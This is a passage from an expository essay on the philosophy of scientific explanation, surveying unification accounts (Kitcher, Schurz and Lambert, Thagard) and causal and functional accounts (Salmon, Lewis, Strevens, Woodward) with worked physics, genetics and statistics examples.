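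The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that the definition excludes too much, because it allows only atomic statements to explain. Suppose a law S divides into independently acceptable parts A and B. Then A and B are already among the consequences of S, and together they amount to S, so adding S to the set cannot make it smaller. But many good explanations need two separate laws. One of Kitcher's examples, which Mulnix reports, is the law for a gas that expands or contracts without gaining or losing heat:

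pV^γ = constant

For air, γ is about 1.4, so quickly squeezing air into half its volume raises its pressure by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, whereas the pressure would only double if the temperature stayed the same. Physicists derive this law from the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics (conservation of energy). The derivation needs both laws, but we have separate evidence for each, so their conjunction is not atomic and the derivation explains nothing on Friedman's definition.

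It is doubtful whether any fundamental law is atomic either. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation, which we can divide into separate laws for pairs of astronomical bodies, for one astronomical body and one smaller body, and for pairs of smaller bodies. The planets support the first, falling apples support the second, and Henry Cavendish's laboratory measurement of the attraction between lead balls supports the third. If only atomic statements explain, and we can divide Newton's law in this way, it explains nothing. A later paper, *Explanation = Unification?*, argues that a change to Friedman's definition meets Kitcher's objection, but that the notion of independent acceptability faces other serious objections.

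### Fewer patterns of argument

Kitcher kept the connection between explanation and unification but did not measure unification by counting laws. He noticed that people who explain things with Newtonian mechanics do not use many fewer laws than they derive, because each case needs further laws about the forces and masses involved. But he was struck that they always use the same kinds of law in the same way. He first developed this idea in 1981 and gave the fullest version in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

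Kitcher's examples include a pattern from the early days of genetics, which looks like this in a simplified form:

1. There are two variants of a gene, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Organisms with AA or Aa have trait P, and organisms with aa have trait P′.
3. The two parents have the gene pairs G₁ and G₂.
4. Each parent passes on either of its two variants with probability ½.
5. So the expected proportions of gene pairs among the offspring are D.
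6. So the expected proportions of traits among the offspring are E.

An argument pattern consists of a series of schematic sentences, their filling instructions and a classification. Schematic sentences, like these, have dummy letters in place of some of the non-logical words. Filling instructions specify what replaces each letter, such as the name of a trait for P. A classification identifies which lines are premises and how the others follow from them. Here, lines 1 to 4 are the premises, and the rest follow by the rules of probability.

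If P is tallness in peas, P′ is shortness and both parents are Aa, we should expect a quarter of the offspring to be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so three quarters should be tall. If P′ is sickle-cell anaemia and both parents carry one copy of the gene variant for it, we should expect a quarter of their children to have the disease. The two derivations concern very different organisms but are instances of one pattern.

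In later genetics, the ½ in line 4 also becomes a letter, which allows for meiotic drive. Line 4 is then no longer a general law about genes, but biologists still have a pattern they can use repeatedly. This improves on Hempel's model, which had trouble with Mendel's law because the law has exceptions. Kitcher thinks that knowing a theory partly means mastering its patterns. This would explain why a student can recite Newton's laws and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter.

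Some patterns are too easy to satisfy. For example, every argument is an instance of "some premises, therefore some conclusion". Kitcher calls a pattern more stringent the more tightly it restricts the logical form or vocabulary of its instances.

Let K be the set of statements that scientists accept at some time. Many different sets of derivations lead from some members of K to others. Kitcher ranks a set higher the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it uses and the more stringent those patterns are. The explanatory store, E(K), is the highest-ranked set, and a derivation is an acceptable explanation, for people who believe K, only if it belongs to E(K). Anyone who uses a pattern must also accept all its acceptable instances. For example, someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars can't refuse to explain the path of Venus in the same way.

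Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three criteria against one another. He hopes that when two systems have different virtues, there will usually be a third that combines them, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is so.

### Flagpoles and salt again

Whether the account excludes the bad derivations depends on how they affect these totals. We ordinarily explain an object's size by how it originated and what has happened to it since. A flagpole is 10 m tall because somebody made it that tall and nothing has shortened it. Kitcher calls this the origin-and-development pattern, and it also works for mountains, stars and animals. The rival shadow pattern derives an object's size from its shadow and the position of the light.

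Suppose that K contains the sizes of just ten objects, that we know the history of all ten, and that six of them cast shadows. Then the possible systems compare as follows:

| System | Patterns | Sizes derived |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and development only | 1 | 10 |
| Origin and development, plus shadows | 2 | 10 |
| Shadows only | 1 | 6 |

The first system is better than the second because it has fewer patterns, and better than the third because it has more conclusions. So the derivation of the pole's height from its shadow does not belong to E(K).

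Someone might object that even a tower in the dark *would* cast a shadow of a certain length if a light shone on it, so perhaps we can derive every object's size from such a disposition. Kitcher replies that the dispositions would differ too much from object to object. We would have to coat a sheet of glass with paint before it cast a shadow, unroll the gut of an embryo, and coat a DNA molecule and irradiate it. We could describe all of these as one property only by joining them with "or". Kitcher rules out such descriptions by requiring patterns to use only projectable predicates, meaning those that we are willing to extend from observed cases to new ones. The system therefore needs many shadow patterns, which makes it less unified than its rival.

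A similar argument applies to hexed salt. Chemists derive the fact that salt dissolves from its molecular structure, whether or not the salt has been hexed. If we replace their pattern of derivation with one that appeals to hexing, we can no longer derive that ordinary salt dissolves, and if we keep both, we have one more pattern than we need.

Woodward objects that the answer about flagpoles works only because some objects happen not to cast shadows. If every object stood in enough light for us to work out all its dimensions from its shadows, the first and third rows of the table would tie, yet shadows would still not explain the heights of flagpoles. Gijsbers (2011) points out in *Explanation and determination* that our ignorance causes trouble too. We may know the length of a pole's shadow and the position of the sun, but nothing about how the pole came to be there. Then we can derive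 the pole's height only by using the shadow pattern, and enough such cases will justify adding that pattern. Gijsbers thinks Kitcher can avoid this only by assuming that we have all the relevant information, which is a large concession for a theory about the beliefs people actually have.

### Which comes first, causes or explanations?

Most people would say that the shadow fails to explain the pole because it doesn't cause it. Kitcher agrees that the shadow is not a cause, but he thinks causation depends on explanation. He writes that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation." In his view, we regard the pole as the cause because the best system derives shadows from poles.

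On Kitcher's account, our distant ancestors tried to organise their beliefs and came to regard some phenomena as dependent on others. They passed this picture on, later generations improved it, and each of us absorbs it in childhood as we learn to talk. A child can therefore say that the ball broke the window without having compared systems of argument. The view is attractive because it doesn't take causation for granted, which Hempel had also wanted to avoid.

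If Kitcher is right, unification should give explanations the same direction as our causal judgments. Barnes (1992) argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that it is intrinsically unable to do so. The usual example is the solar system under Newton's laws. These laws relate forces to accelerations, and reversing time changes the sign of every velocity but leaves the accelerations the same. A film of the planets run backwards would therefore also obey Newton's laws. So we can derive earlier states, such as the eclipse of a century ago, from later ones just as well as we can derive later states from earlier ones.

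Suppose we pick ten dates and use the state of the planets on one date to derive their state on another. The 45 pairs of dates give 45 derivations that run forwards in time and 45 that run backwards. The forward derivations yield the state of the planets on every date but the first, and the backward ones yield it on every date but the last. Both use the same laws and the same kind of premises. Requiring the conclusion to concern a later date than the premises would make the pattern more stringent, but so would requiring an earlier date, and to the same degree. Kitcher's three criteria therefore rank the two sets of derivations equally, although nearly everyone thinks that the present state of the planets causes and explains their future state, and not the reverse.

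One possible reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, is that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, so the two kinds of derivation are equally explanatory. This is reasonable for planets, but Kitcher can't adopt it because he claims to recover our ordinary judgments about causes. It is also hard to limit to planets. Gijsbers describes an "end-and-regression" pattern, which starts from an object's final state and the changes it has gone through, and works back to its earlier states. On this pattern, the flagpole was 10 m tall when it left the workshop because it is 10 m tall now. If physics works equally well in both directions and we know enough, this pattern is as unifying as the origin-and-development pattern. It can't be rejected for applying to too few things, as the shadow pattern was.

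So Barnes's objection seems to succeed against the claim that all causal direction comes from unification, but unification may still have something to do with explanation. Salmon, for one, came to think that unifying and causal explanations complement each other.

### Does only the best system explain?

Kitcher has to say that deriving the pole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height at all, even badly. He can say so because E(K) contains only the derivations of the best system. Woodward objected in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that on this view only the most unified theory explains anything. Yet we usually think that a theory can explain something even if a more unified theory explains it better. If Kitcher allowed less unified systems to explain to a lesser degree, the shadow would explain the pole's height a little.

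Kitcher has a partial answer. When biologists learned how genes work at the molecular level, they could derive premises that earlier geneticists had assumed, such as which gene pairs produce which traits. The older derivations became parts of longer ones. But this answer helps only when the new theory extends the old explanation, and sometimes one fact has several unrelated explanations. In Gijsbers's example, no member of a town's Rotary club belongs to its Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club because everyone in the Rotary club is bald. There may also be a deeper sociological explanation, but it is hard to see why that should make the first one worthless.

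The same club raises the opposite problem. Suppose all we know about the town is a list of its inhabitants, their clubs and whether they are bald. The pattern "X is in the Rotary club, everyone in the Rotary club is bald, so X is bald" gives us as many conclusions as the club has members. If the club is large enough, these conclusions outweigh the disadvantage of adding a pattern, and Kitcher's account implies that John is bald because he is in the Rotary club. Kitcher could fairly reply that "member of the Rotary club" isn't projectable, since we wouldn't expect the next person who joins to be bald. But projectability would then serve much of the purpose that laws served for Hempel.

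Woodward argues more generally that Kitcher's kind of unification is really information compression. In statistics, for example, factor analysis can summarise the scores on many intelligence tests with a single common factor. In the simplest case, each test has a loading, a number that measures how closely it goes with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With ten tests, we can derive all 45 correlations from ten loadings, using the same pattern of argument each time. This is very economical, but Woodward doubts that we learn anything from it about what causes people to do well on the tests. A defender of unification could answer that it explains the correlations without citing causes. But someone who doesn't already accept the unificationist theory will want a reason to call this an explanation rather than a summary.

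### Underived facts

Counting patterns also has a technical problem, which Kitcher recognised in 1981. We can replace any pattern that yields a set of conclusions with the pattern "p, therefore p", where the filling instructions allow p to be any of those conclusions. The new pattern is at least as stringent and yields the same conclusions, but each conclusion now explains itself. Kitcher responded by rejecting any pattern that would yield every sentence if we loosened its filling instructions. Gijsbers gives a counterexample, "x is bigger than the Moon, therefore x is bigger than the Moon". However much we loosen the instructions for x, this pattern yields only sentences about things being bigger than the Moon, so Kitcher's rule doesn't exclude it.

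The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoided the problem in 1994 by counting what a system leaves underived. As Gijsbers describes their theory, a person's knowledge consists of statements and the arguments the person has mastered, which may be deductive or merely probable. Some statements are basic, and the others are assimilated, meaning that the person can infer them from the basic ones. Assimilating an observed fact counts toward unification, and adding a basic hypothesis counts against it. An answer to "Why P?" gives understanding of P only if it connects P to other things the person knows and makes the person's knowledge as a whole more unified.

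Suppose, for illustration, that a new hypothesis lowers a system's unification score by 3 points and each newly assimilated fact raises it by 1 (Schurz and Lambert give no exact values). A hypothesis that accounts for only one fact then lowers the score by 2, and one that accounts for five raises it by 2. "p, therefore p" does not raise the score, because p remains basic. Gijsbers sums up their notion of unification as "coherence minus circularity". Schurz and Lambert include causal beliefs in a person's knowledge and give a bonus to arguments that run from causes to effects, rather than trying to derive causal direction from unification.

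Unlike Kitcher's theory, theirs describes what an explanation does for a person with particular beliefs. Schurz gives the example of someone who sees a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor window. "He was falling past the fifth floor a second ago" is true and implies what happened, but it fits no better into what the observer knows than the original fact did. "The fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet" fits well, since the observer knows that fire brigades run such tests.

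Gijsbers doubts that an explanation must improve the fit. If the brigade's test implies that Peter falls, then the test cannot be more probable than the fall, so in that sense we have explained one surprising fact by another that is at least as surprising. Gijsbers also gives a historical example. In 1900 Max Planck accounted for the light given off by hot bodies by supposing that energy comes in separate packets. This undid many connections in the established wave theory of light, and Planck himself was unwilling to believe it. Schurz and Lambert could say that the packets began to explain the light once physicists had rebuilt the rest of their theory around them. But it would be odd if whether the packets explained the light depended on what else physicists believed. Hempel and Oppenheim had required true premises partly to avoid making explanation depend on belief in this way.

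### Coherence as a reason for belief

Gijsbers concludes that unification is a reason to believe the premises of an explanation, not what makes them explain. The philosopher Paul Thagard's 1989 theory of explanatory coherence is explicitly about what to believe. It starts from judgments that certain statements explain others. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with one another, though less strongly when more of them are needed. Contradictory statements count against each other, and reports of observations have some credibility of their own. Thagard's computer program, ECHO, treats the statements as points in a network with positive and negative links, and adjusts their levels of acceptance until the levels stop changing. In one of his examples, the network settled in favour of Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion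 over the older phlogiston theory.

Thagard's theory shows how explaining many facts can count in favour of a hypothesis, but it can't define explanation, because it takes explanatory links as input. If we entered a link from the witch's touch to the dissolving of the salt, ECHO would treat it like any other. Coherence also can't give explanations a direction, because if the height of the pole coheres with the length of the shadow, the length coheres with the height too.

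Both theories require more than compatibility for a fact to fit into a system. Schurz and Lambert require an argument that connects the new fact with others and leaves fewer things unexplained, while Thagard requires an explanation or an analogy. Kepler's laws and Boyle's law are compatible, but on either theory that alone doesn't make them fit together. Planck's case suggests that an explanation doesn't even have to avoid conflict, though it is easier to believe if it does.

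## What does citing causes add?

Salmon held that a shadow doesn't explain the height of a flagpole, and the pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, because neither is a cause. Angela Potochnik observes in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* that causal accounts are now dominant partly because it is widely agreed that causes explain effects but not the reverse.

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, added an argument about time. Suppose you have pumped up a 200-litre air mattress, and the air inside is at 20°C and a pressure of 105 kilopascals. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the amount of air in moles:

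n = pV/RT = (105,000 × 0.2)/(8.31 × 293) ≈ 8.6

On Hempel's model, the state of the mattress now would therefore explain how much air you blew into it earlier. We can usually infer the past more easily than the future, because the past leaves tree rings, fossils and diaries. Explanation goes the other way, from earlier to later, and Salmon took this as a reason to doubt that explanations are arguments. He also thought that non-causal regularities themselves need explaining. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides vary with the Moon, but they rightly believed that they did not understand why.

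Hempel had refused to take causation for granted, so Salmon needed to say what causes are. He tried twice.

### Statistical relevance

His first attempt, from 1971, used only probabilities. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to a property B if

P(B|A.C) ≠ P(B|A)

The left side is the probability that a member of A has B, given that it also has C. Among males, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant, though they are relevant among women. Hexing salt is also irrelevant to whether it dissolves, because hexing doesn't change the probability.

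To explain why a member of A has B, we first give the overall probability of B in A. We then divide A into groups with different probabilities of B, state those probabilities, and say which group that member belongs to. Each group must be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would divide it into subgroups with different probabilities of B.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only two things affect whether people with streptococcal infections recover quickly: whether they take penicillin and whether their strain resists it. The encyclopedia gives no figures, so the ones here are invented.

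| Probability of quick recovery | Ordinary strain | Resistant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes penicillin | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takes none | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The four combinations form only two groups, because three of them have the same probability of quick recovery. If 60% of patients have an ordinary strain and take penicillin, the overall probability of quick recovery is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. We explain Jones's recovery by giving the three probabilities of quick recovery (0.9, 0.4 and 0.7) and adding that Jones took penicillin for an ordinary strain.

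An outcome doesn't have to be probable to be explained this way. If Smith took no penicillin and recovered quickly anyway, the same figures explain the recovery, although Smith's chances were below average. They would also have explained why Smith stayed ill. Salmon knew that many people would find this odd, but he thought that if an outcome really is a matter of chance, we understand an unlikely result just as well as a likely one. The soldiers who watched an atomic test code-named Smokey in 1957 are a good example. Eight of the 2,235 later had leukaemia, which is only about 0.36% but more than one would normally expect. It seems perverse to deny that the radiation helps explain the disease just because most of the soldiers escaped it.

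The model handles the direction of explanation less well. If C makes B more probable, then B also makes C more probable, so statistical relevance is symmetric.

It also fails to tell different causal arrangements apart. In one of Salmon's examples, a mother may carry a gene for colour-blindness, which each of her sons has an even chance of inheriting. If one mother in ten is a carrier and only carriers have colour-blind sons, a boy has a 5% chance of being colour-blind, but a boy with a colour-blind brother has a 50% chance. Once we know that the mother is a carrier, each son's chance is 50% whether or not his brother is colour-blind, and the chance that both are colour-blind is 25%. The gene is a common cause of the two cases, and philosophers say that it "screens off" one from the other.

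A causal chain with suitable probabilities would yield exactly the same figures, including the screening off. In this chain, an older brother's colour-blindness gives the mother the gene, and she then passes it on to the younger brother. We reject this absurd story because we know that the mother had her genes before she had her sons, but we don't learn that from the statistics. Often we don't know the order of events. Sleeplessness might cause both low mood and headaches, or low mood might cause sleeplessness, which then causes headaches. Either could produce the same statistics, but treating the low mood would relieve the headaches only in the second case.

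By 1978 Salmon had changed his mind. He wrote that a list of statistically relevant factors was not a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". He now thought we also had to explain causally why those factors were relevant.

### Processes, marks and shadows

Salmon's second attempt began with physical processes. A car that scrapes a stone wall carries the dent down the road. The car's shadow also changes shape as it crosses the wall, but returns to its old shape on the other side. Salmon calls the car a causal process because it can transmit a mark, and the shadow a pseudo-process because it can't.

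To avoid appealing to the mysterious power that Hume had warned against, Salmon said that a process transmits a mark if the mark is present at each later stage without anything renewing it. He adapted this idea from Bertrand Russell's treatment of Zeno's arrow, which gets from the bow to the target simply by being at each point in between at the right moment.

Processes change one another in causal interactions. When two beams of light cross, each continues unchanged, so they intersect without interacting. But when a photon hits an electron, both change, and the changes are correlated. Suppose the photon has a 0.1 chance of leaving with a certain energy, and the electron a 0.1 chance of leaving with the rest. If these outcomes were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.01. The probability is instead 0.1, because energy is conserved and neither outcome can occur without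 the other. The collision is the common cause of both outcomes, but it does not screen them off from each other, and Salmon used this feature to define an interaction.

On this causal-mechanical model, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it, and sometimes also those that make it up. In the leukaemia case, nuclei split in the bomb, gamma rays travel from the bomb to the person, and some of them damage cells. In the flagpole case, sunlight travels towards the ground and the pole absorbs some of it, but no process runs from the shadow to the pole to determine its height.

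The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that the model doesn't specify which features of a causal process explain an outcome. When a player strikes a billiard ball, the cue gives it momentum and leaves a smudge of blue chalk on it. The ball carries both to the place where it hits a second ball. Both are marks that a causal process transmits, but only the momentum explains how the second ball moves. Mr Jones's pills raise the same problem. They dissolve, enter his blood and break down through causal processes, but those processes don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

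Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as momentum and electric charge. A chalk smudge no longer counts, but a ball can carry charge and spin as well as momentum, and we still need to know which of them matters. In 1997 he accepted this objection and proposed that explanations need both causal processes and statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this may not be enough, since rival causal claims might agree about both.

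Tracing causal processes can also give us too much detail. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. If we could follow every one as the gas expands into a larger container, we would have a complete causal account of how the gas reached its final pressure. But we would not have learned that almost any other set of molecular paths would have led to the same pressure, which is surely part of why the gas reached it.

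In 1990 Salmon proposed that causal and unifying explanations complement each other. His example was a boy's helium balloon that moved towards the front of an aeroplane cabin as the plane accelerated for take-off. The causal explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, which becomes denser at the back, and the light balloon moves towards the thinner air in front. The unifying explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to a gravitational field. The accelerating cabin is like one with extra gravity pulling backwards, so the balloon moves forwards, just as it normally rises against gravity. Salmon thought both explanations legitimate, though only the first would have suited the boy. A strict causal theorist could reply that the second also cites a cause, the plane's acceleration, and merely describes its effect more generally.

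### Any information about causes

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis required much less of an explanation than Salmon did. He argued that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, as well as the causes of each of these, and so on back through the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Nobody could describe all of it, so every explanation is partial.

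On this view, "You knocked the table" can explain the spilled ink, even though it leaves out most of the causes. Hempel had compared a rough causal claim to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that the treasure is more like a shipwreck's, scattered over the sea bed, where every coin is worth having and you will never find them all. A deduction from laws may give more information than the remark about the table, but there is no reason to treat that amount as the right one.

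Lewis was also generous about what counts as information. If a CIA man was present when a dignitary suddenly died, and we ask why he was there, we learn from the answer "just coincidence" that no plot brought him there. Even saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" gives some information, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants who sell it secretly give their customers another drug.

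This notion is so broad that Lewis could argue that every explanation of a particular event is causal. He considered Hempel's example of light that passes through a point because the point lies on the quickest path. Lewis said that if this explains anything, it does so because the listener already knows that light bends according to the material it meets, and so learns something about the material along the light's path.

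A harder case is a collapsing star that stops because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons to occupy the same state. As Lewis presents the case, nothing pushes back, and there is no further state for the star to enter. He answered that we still learn something about the causal history, because we learn that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself, just as the best information about arctic penguins is that there aren't any. But if someone told us only that nothing made the star stop, we would be more puzzled than before. The exclusion principle explains why the star stops, and it is a stretch to call that explanation causal on the grounds that it implies a certain cause is absent.

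The other difficulty is that the grandmother's birth is as much a part of the crash's causal history as the driver's drunkenness. Lewis could say that people who ask about crashes usually want to hear about drink. Like van Fraassen, he noticed that a contrast can narrow the range of relevant causes. For example, Monash University's invitation explains why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. His liking for good philosophy does not, because it would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. But when someone asks why the crash happened without giving a contrast, Lewis holds that which causes to cite depends only on that person's interests. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that his theory does not adequately explain what makes one explanation deeper than another.

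### Keeping what makes a difference

Michael Strevens wants the event itself to settle which of its causes are relevant. He calls his account "kairetic", from a Greek word for a decisive point. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, develops the method from an older theory by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In his main example, a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. We start with true premises that entail the breaking:

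1. The prince threw a ball weighing exactly 2 kg in a certain direction at a certain speed.
2. Nothing interfered with its flight.
3. The jar was standing where the ball arrived.
4. A stout courtier stood nearby and exerted a tiny gravitational pull on the ball.
5. By the laws of physics, such a ball strikes such a jar hard enough to break it.

Every premise must describe a causal influence on the breaking, a law by which such an influence works, or a background condition that the law needs. This excludes mere correlations. Suppose horns sound on both sides of the Bosphorus at the same moment every day, and soldiers on the Asian shore assemble when they hear theirs. The sounding of the European horn lets us deduce that the soldiers assemble, but they can't hear that horn, so the premise is not allowed. The derivation must also go from cause to effect.

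Next, we remove every premise the derivation doesn't need. Removing a premise leaves open whether it is true. We can remove the premise about the courtier, because the others entail that the jar breaks whether he was there or not, but we have to keep the one about the throw. Then we make the remaining premises as weak as we can while they still entail that the jar breaks. The ball's exact weight doesn't matter, so "2 kg" might become "between 1 kg and 10 kg", with an upper limit because nobody could throw a much heavier ball. The facts that remain are the difference-makers, and on Strevens's account they explain why the jar broke. If we had asked why each fragment flew exactly where it did, we would have had to keep the premise about the courtier.

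The procedure removes the chalk from the explanation of the billiard ball's motion and the pills from the explanation about Mr Jones. It also handles backup causes. Suppose the sultan's mother was waiting with a second cannonball and would certainly have broken the jar if the prince had not. The jar would then have broken even without his throw, but his throw still broke it. Strevens's procedure correctly counts the throw as a cause because the derivation need not mention her. A derivation that relied on her ball would need the false premise that it reached the jar.

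*Depth* (Strevens, 2011) applies the same idea to explanations that seem to ignore causes. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Strevens argues that a good causal explanation should leave out the marble's path, because the path made no difference to where the marble ended up, whereas some philosophers have denied that explanations without the path are causal. Similarly, physicists explaining Boyle's law assume that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but this makes no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, and the false assumption is a way to tell the reader this.

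### How similar must the causes be?

There must be a limit to how far we weaken a premise. If a rock broke a window, we could replace "a rock hit it" with "a rock hit it or a sonic boom shook it", and the window would still have to break. If we kept adding alternatives, the premise could end up meaning little more than "something broke the window". Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the processes a premise allows must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth* describes the procedure as seeking the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

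The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists several worries about this requirement. It is unclear whether physics provides any objective measure of which processes are neighbours. Strevens counts the flight of wings made from quite different materials as cohesive. But if Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's arrives, Strevens has to say that the two throws are not neighbours, however alike they are. Otherwise the premises might describe Suzy's throw as well as Billy's.

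Biology raises a more serious problem. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations for the number of prey x and of predators y:

dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here a, b, c and d are constants for how fast the prey breed, how often predators catch them, how much the catch adds to the predator population, and how fast predators die. The equations can apply to lions and zebras or to spiders and flies, which have little in common physically. Strevens replies that ecologists take the details of hunting and breeding for granted, as part of a "framework", and that their explanation would be deeper if it spelled them out. Potochnik objects that ecologists seem content with the equations alone. Strevens presents his theory as a description of scientific practice, so he would have trouble replying that ecologists should want more.

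Magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and physicists explain this by showing that most of the physical differences between them don't matter. This resembles Strevens's procedure of removing whatever makes no difference, but what remains is not obviously cohesive. Some philosophers also deny that what remains is causal. If they are right, the procedure might start with only causes and end with an explanation that cites none.

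### Direction in fundamental physics

Causal theories solve the problems that made philosophers turn to them, and no purely logical condition on arguments has done as well. The pole affects the shadow, the pumping fills the mattress, and the witch has no effect on the salt. Once we know the causes, we know what explains what. With Strevens's procedure, we can also say which features of the causes matter.

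But the solution requires causes with a direction, and Strevens needs them in fundamental physics because he builds everything else from there. He allows causal influence to consist in either the transfer of conserved quantities or, as Woodward proposes, what an intervention would change. Some philosophers, following Russell, deny that the relations in fundamental physics are causal. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that those relations lack the asymmetry of ordinary causes. If the influence has no direction, then a derivation of a past eclipse from Newton's laws, for example, has no causal direction to follow.

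Salmon, drawing on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, looked for the direction of causation in patterns of events. When all the lights in a district go out together, we explain the coincidence by an earlier power failure, never by the looting that follows. Reichenbach held that a common cause can screen off two events from each other, while a common effect can do so only if there is also a common cause. Salmon thought this asymmetry gave causation its direction, and he connected it with the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases over time. This approach is promising for blackouts and bombs, but it is harder to apply to a few planets moving under gravity, where such patterns are difficult to find. A causal theorist may have to take the direction from the rest of the world, or admit that physics supplies none in this case.

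### Newton's missing mechanism

Scientists have argued over whether a theory without a causal mechanism explains anything. In Newton's theory, the Moon pulls on the sea instantly across empty space, with nothing travelling between them. Gottfried Leibniz objected that this would require a perpetual miracle. Newton admitted that he did not know the cause of gravity, but thought it enough that gravity exists and follows the laws he had found.

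The dispute is a problem for Salmon in particular. He credits Newton with providing the links that made the tides intelligible, but his own standard requires those links to be continuous processes, and Newton provided none. Lewis doesn't have this problem. On his account, the Moon is a cause because the tides would not have occurred without it. So we can read both sides as agreeing that an explanation needs a cause but disagreeing about what kind. Read this way, the dispute supports the causal view, though not Salmon's version of it.

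Quantum mechanics is a better test. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen pointed out that the theory predicts correlations between distant events. Later theory and experiments confirmed the correlations and ruled out any explanation by causes that act only locally. Salmon reports that Einstein seems to have denied that the theory is explanatory, while Niels Bohr apparently held that it is. In 1984 Salmon sided with the sceptics. By 1990 he thought that quantum mechanics explains the correlations by unifying them under a few general principles, but not by any causal mechanism.

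A causal theorist can reject the first half of that verdict and say that the theory only organises the facts. The drawback of this reply is that people once said the same of science in general. In 1911 the statistician Karl Pearson wrote that "Nobody believes now that science explains anything", by which he meant that science was an economical description. Einstein's dissatisfaction is good evidence that physicists want causes and notice when they are missing, but much weaker evidence that a theory without causes explains nothing, since Bohr knew the same physics and disagreed.

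## Is it enough that variables are functionally related?

Like Pearson, the physicist Ernst Mach thought that science describes the world without finding causes in it. From the 1870s, he argued that physicists should replace the concept of cause with the mathematical concept of a function. In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), he likened the traditional idea of causation to a pharmacy, in which a dose of effect follows a dose of cause. He thought that nature rarely works like this, because many quantities usually depend on one another at once, and that an equation can describe their dependence more exactly than a list of causes and effects.

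The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further in "On the Notion of Cause" (1912–13), calling the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He was attacking the maxim "same cause, same effect". If you put a penny in a slot machine, you expect a ticket, but an earthquake might wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To be sure of the effect, you have to include more and more of the surroundings in the cause, and the fuller the description, the less likely the same cause is to recur. Russell thought that advanced sciences such as astronomy manage without the maxim. Newton's equations give each planet's acceleration as a function of the masses and distances at that moment, and in Russell's words, "there is merely a formula". On this view, some variables "determine" another only in the sense that it is a function of them. Russell accepted that, in this sense, the future determines the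 past just as the past determines the future.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel was more moderate. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he treated causal laws as one type of law among several, and distinguished them from laws of functional dependence, such as the gas law pV = nRT. A chemist may compress a gas at constant temperature and then notice that its pressure has risen, but Nagel pointed out that this order of events belongs to the experiment. The law implies only that pressure, volume and temperature vary together. His functional laws include both Hempel's laws of coexistence and laws that relate a quantity to time, such as Galileo's.

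Mach, Russell and Nagel were writing here more about causes and laws than about explanation. But if science consists largely of functions, and science explains things, then perhaps explaining a quantity's value just means showing how it depends on other quantities.

### What-if questions

Woodward developed this idea into a theory, beginning with "Scientific Explanation" (1979). He proposed that a good explanation must deduce the outcome from a law that relates variables, and that the law must also let us deduce other outcomes when those variables take other values. Such an explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

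In *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, Saatsi and Pexton (2013) discuss an argument that Woodward uses to show what is missing when this condition isn't met: all ravens are black, this bird is a raven, and therefore this bird is black. The deduction is valid, but we can't tell from it what colour the bird would have been if it had not been a raven, or what would have had to be different for ravens to be white. The generalisation relates no variables, so we can't use it to work out how the colour would vary.

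Woodward's favourite example of a good explanation is a textbook derivation of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, which Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, describes. It starts from Coulomb's law, by which a tiny charge dq produces, at a distance s, a field of

dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²)

where ε₀ is a constant. Suppose the wire carries a charge of λ on each metre of its length, and we want the field at a point r metres away from it. We divide the wire into short pieces of length dx, each with a charge of λdx. A piece that lies x metres along the wire from the nearest point is at a distance s = √(r² + x²). Every piece has a partner at the same distance on the other side, and the parts of their fields that point along the wire cancel. What remains points straight away from the wire, and is a fraction r/s of each contribution. Adding up the contributions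 of the whole wire gives

E = (λr/4πε₀) ∫ dx/(r² + x²)^(3/2) = λ/(2πε₀r)

If λ is 1 nanocoulomb per metre, the field is about 180 volts per metre at a distance of 0.1 m, and half that at 0.2 m.

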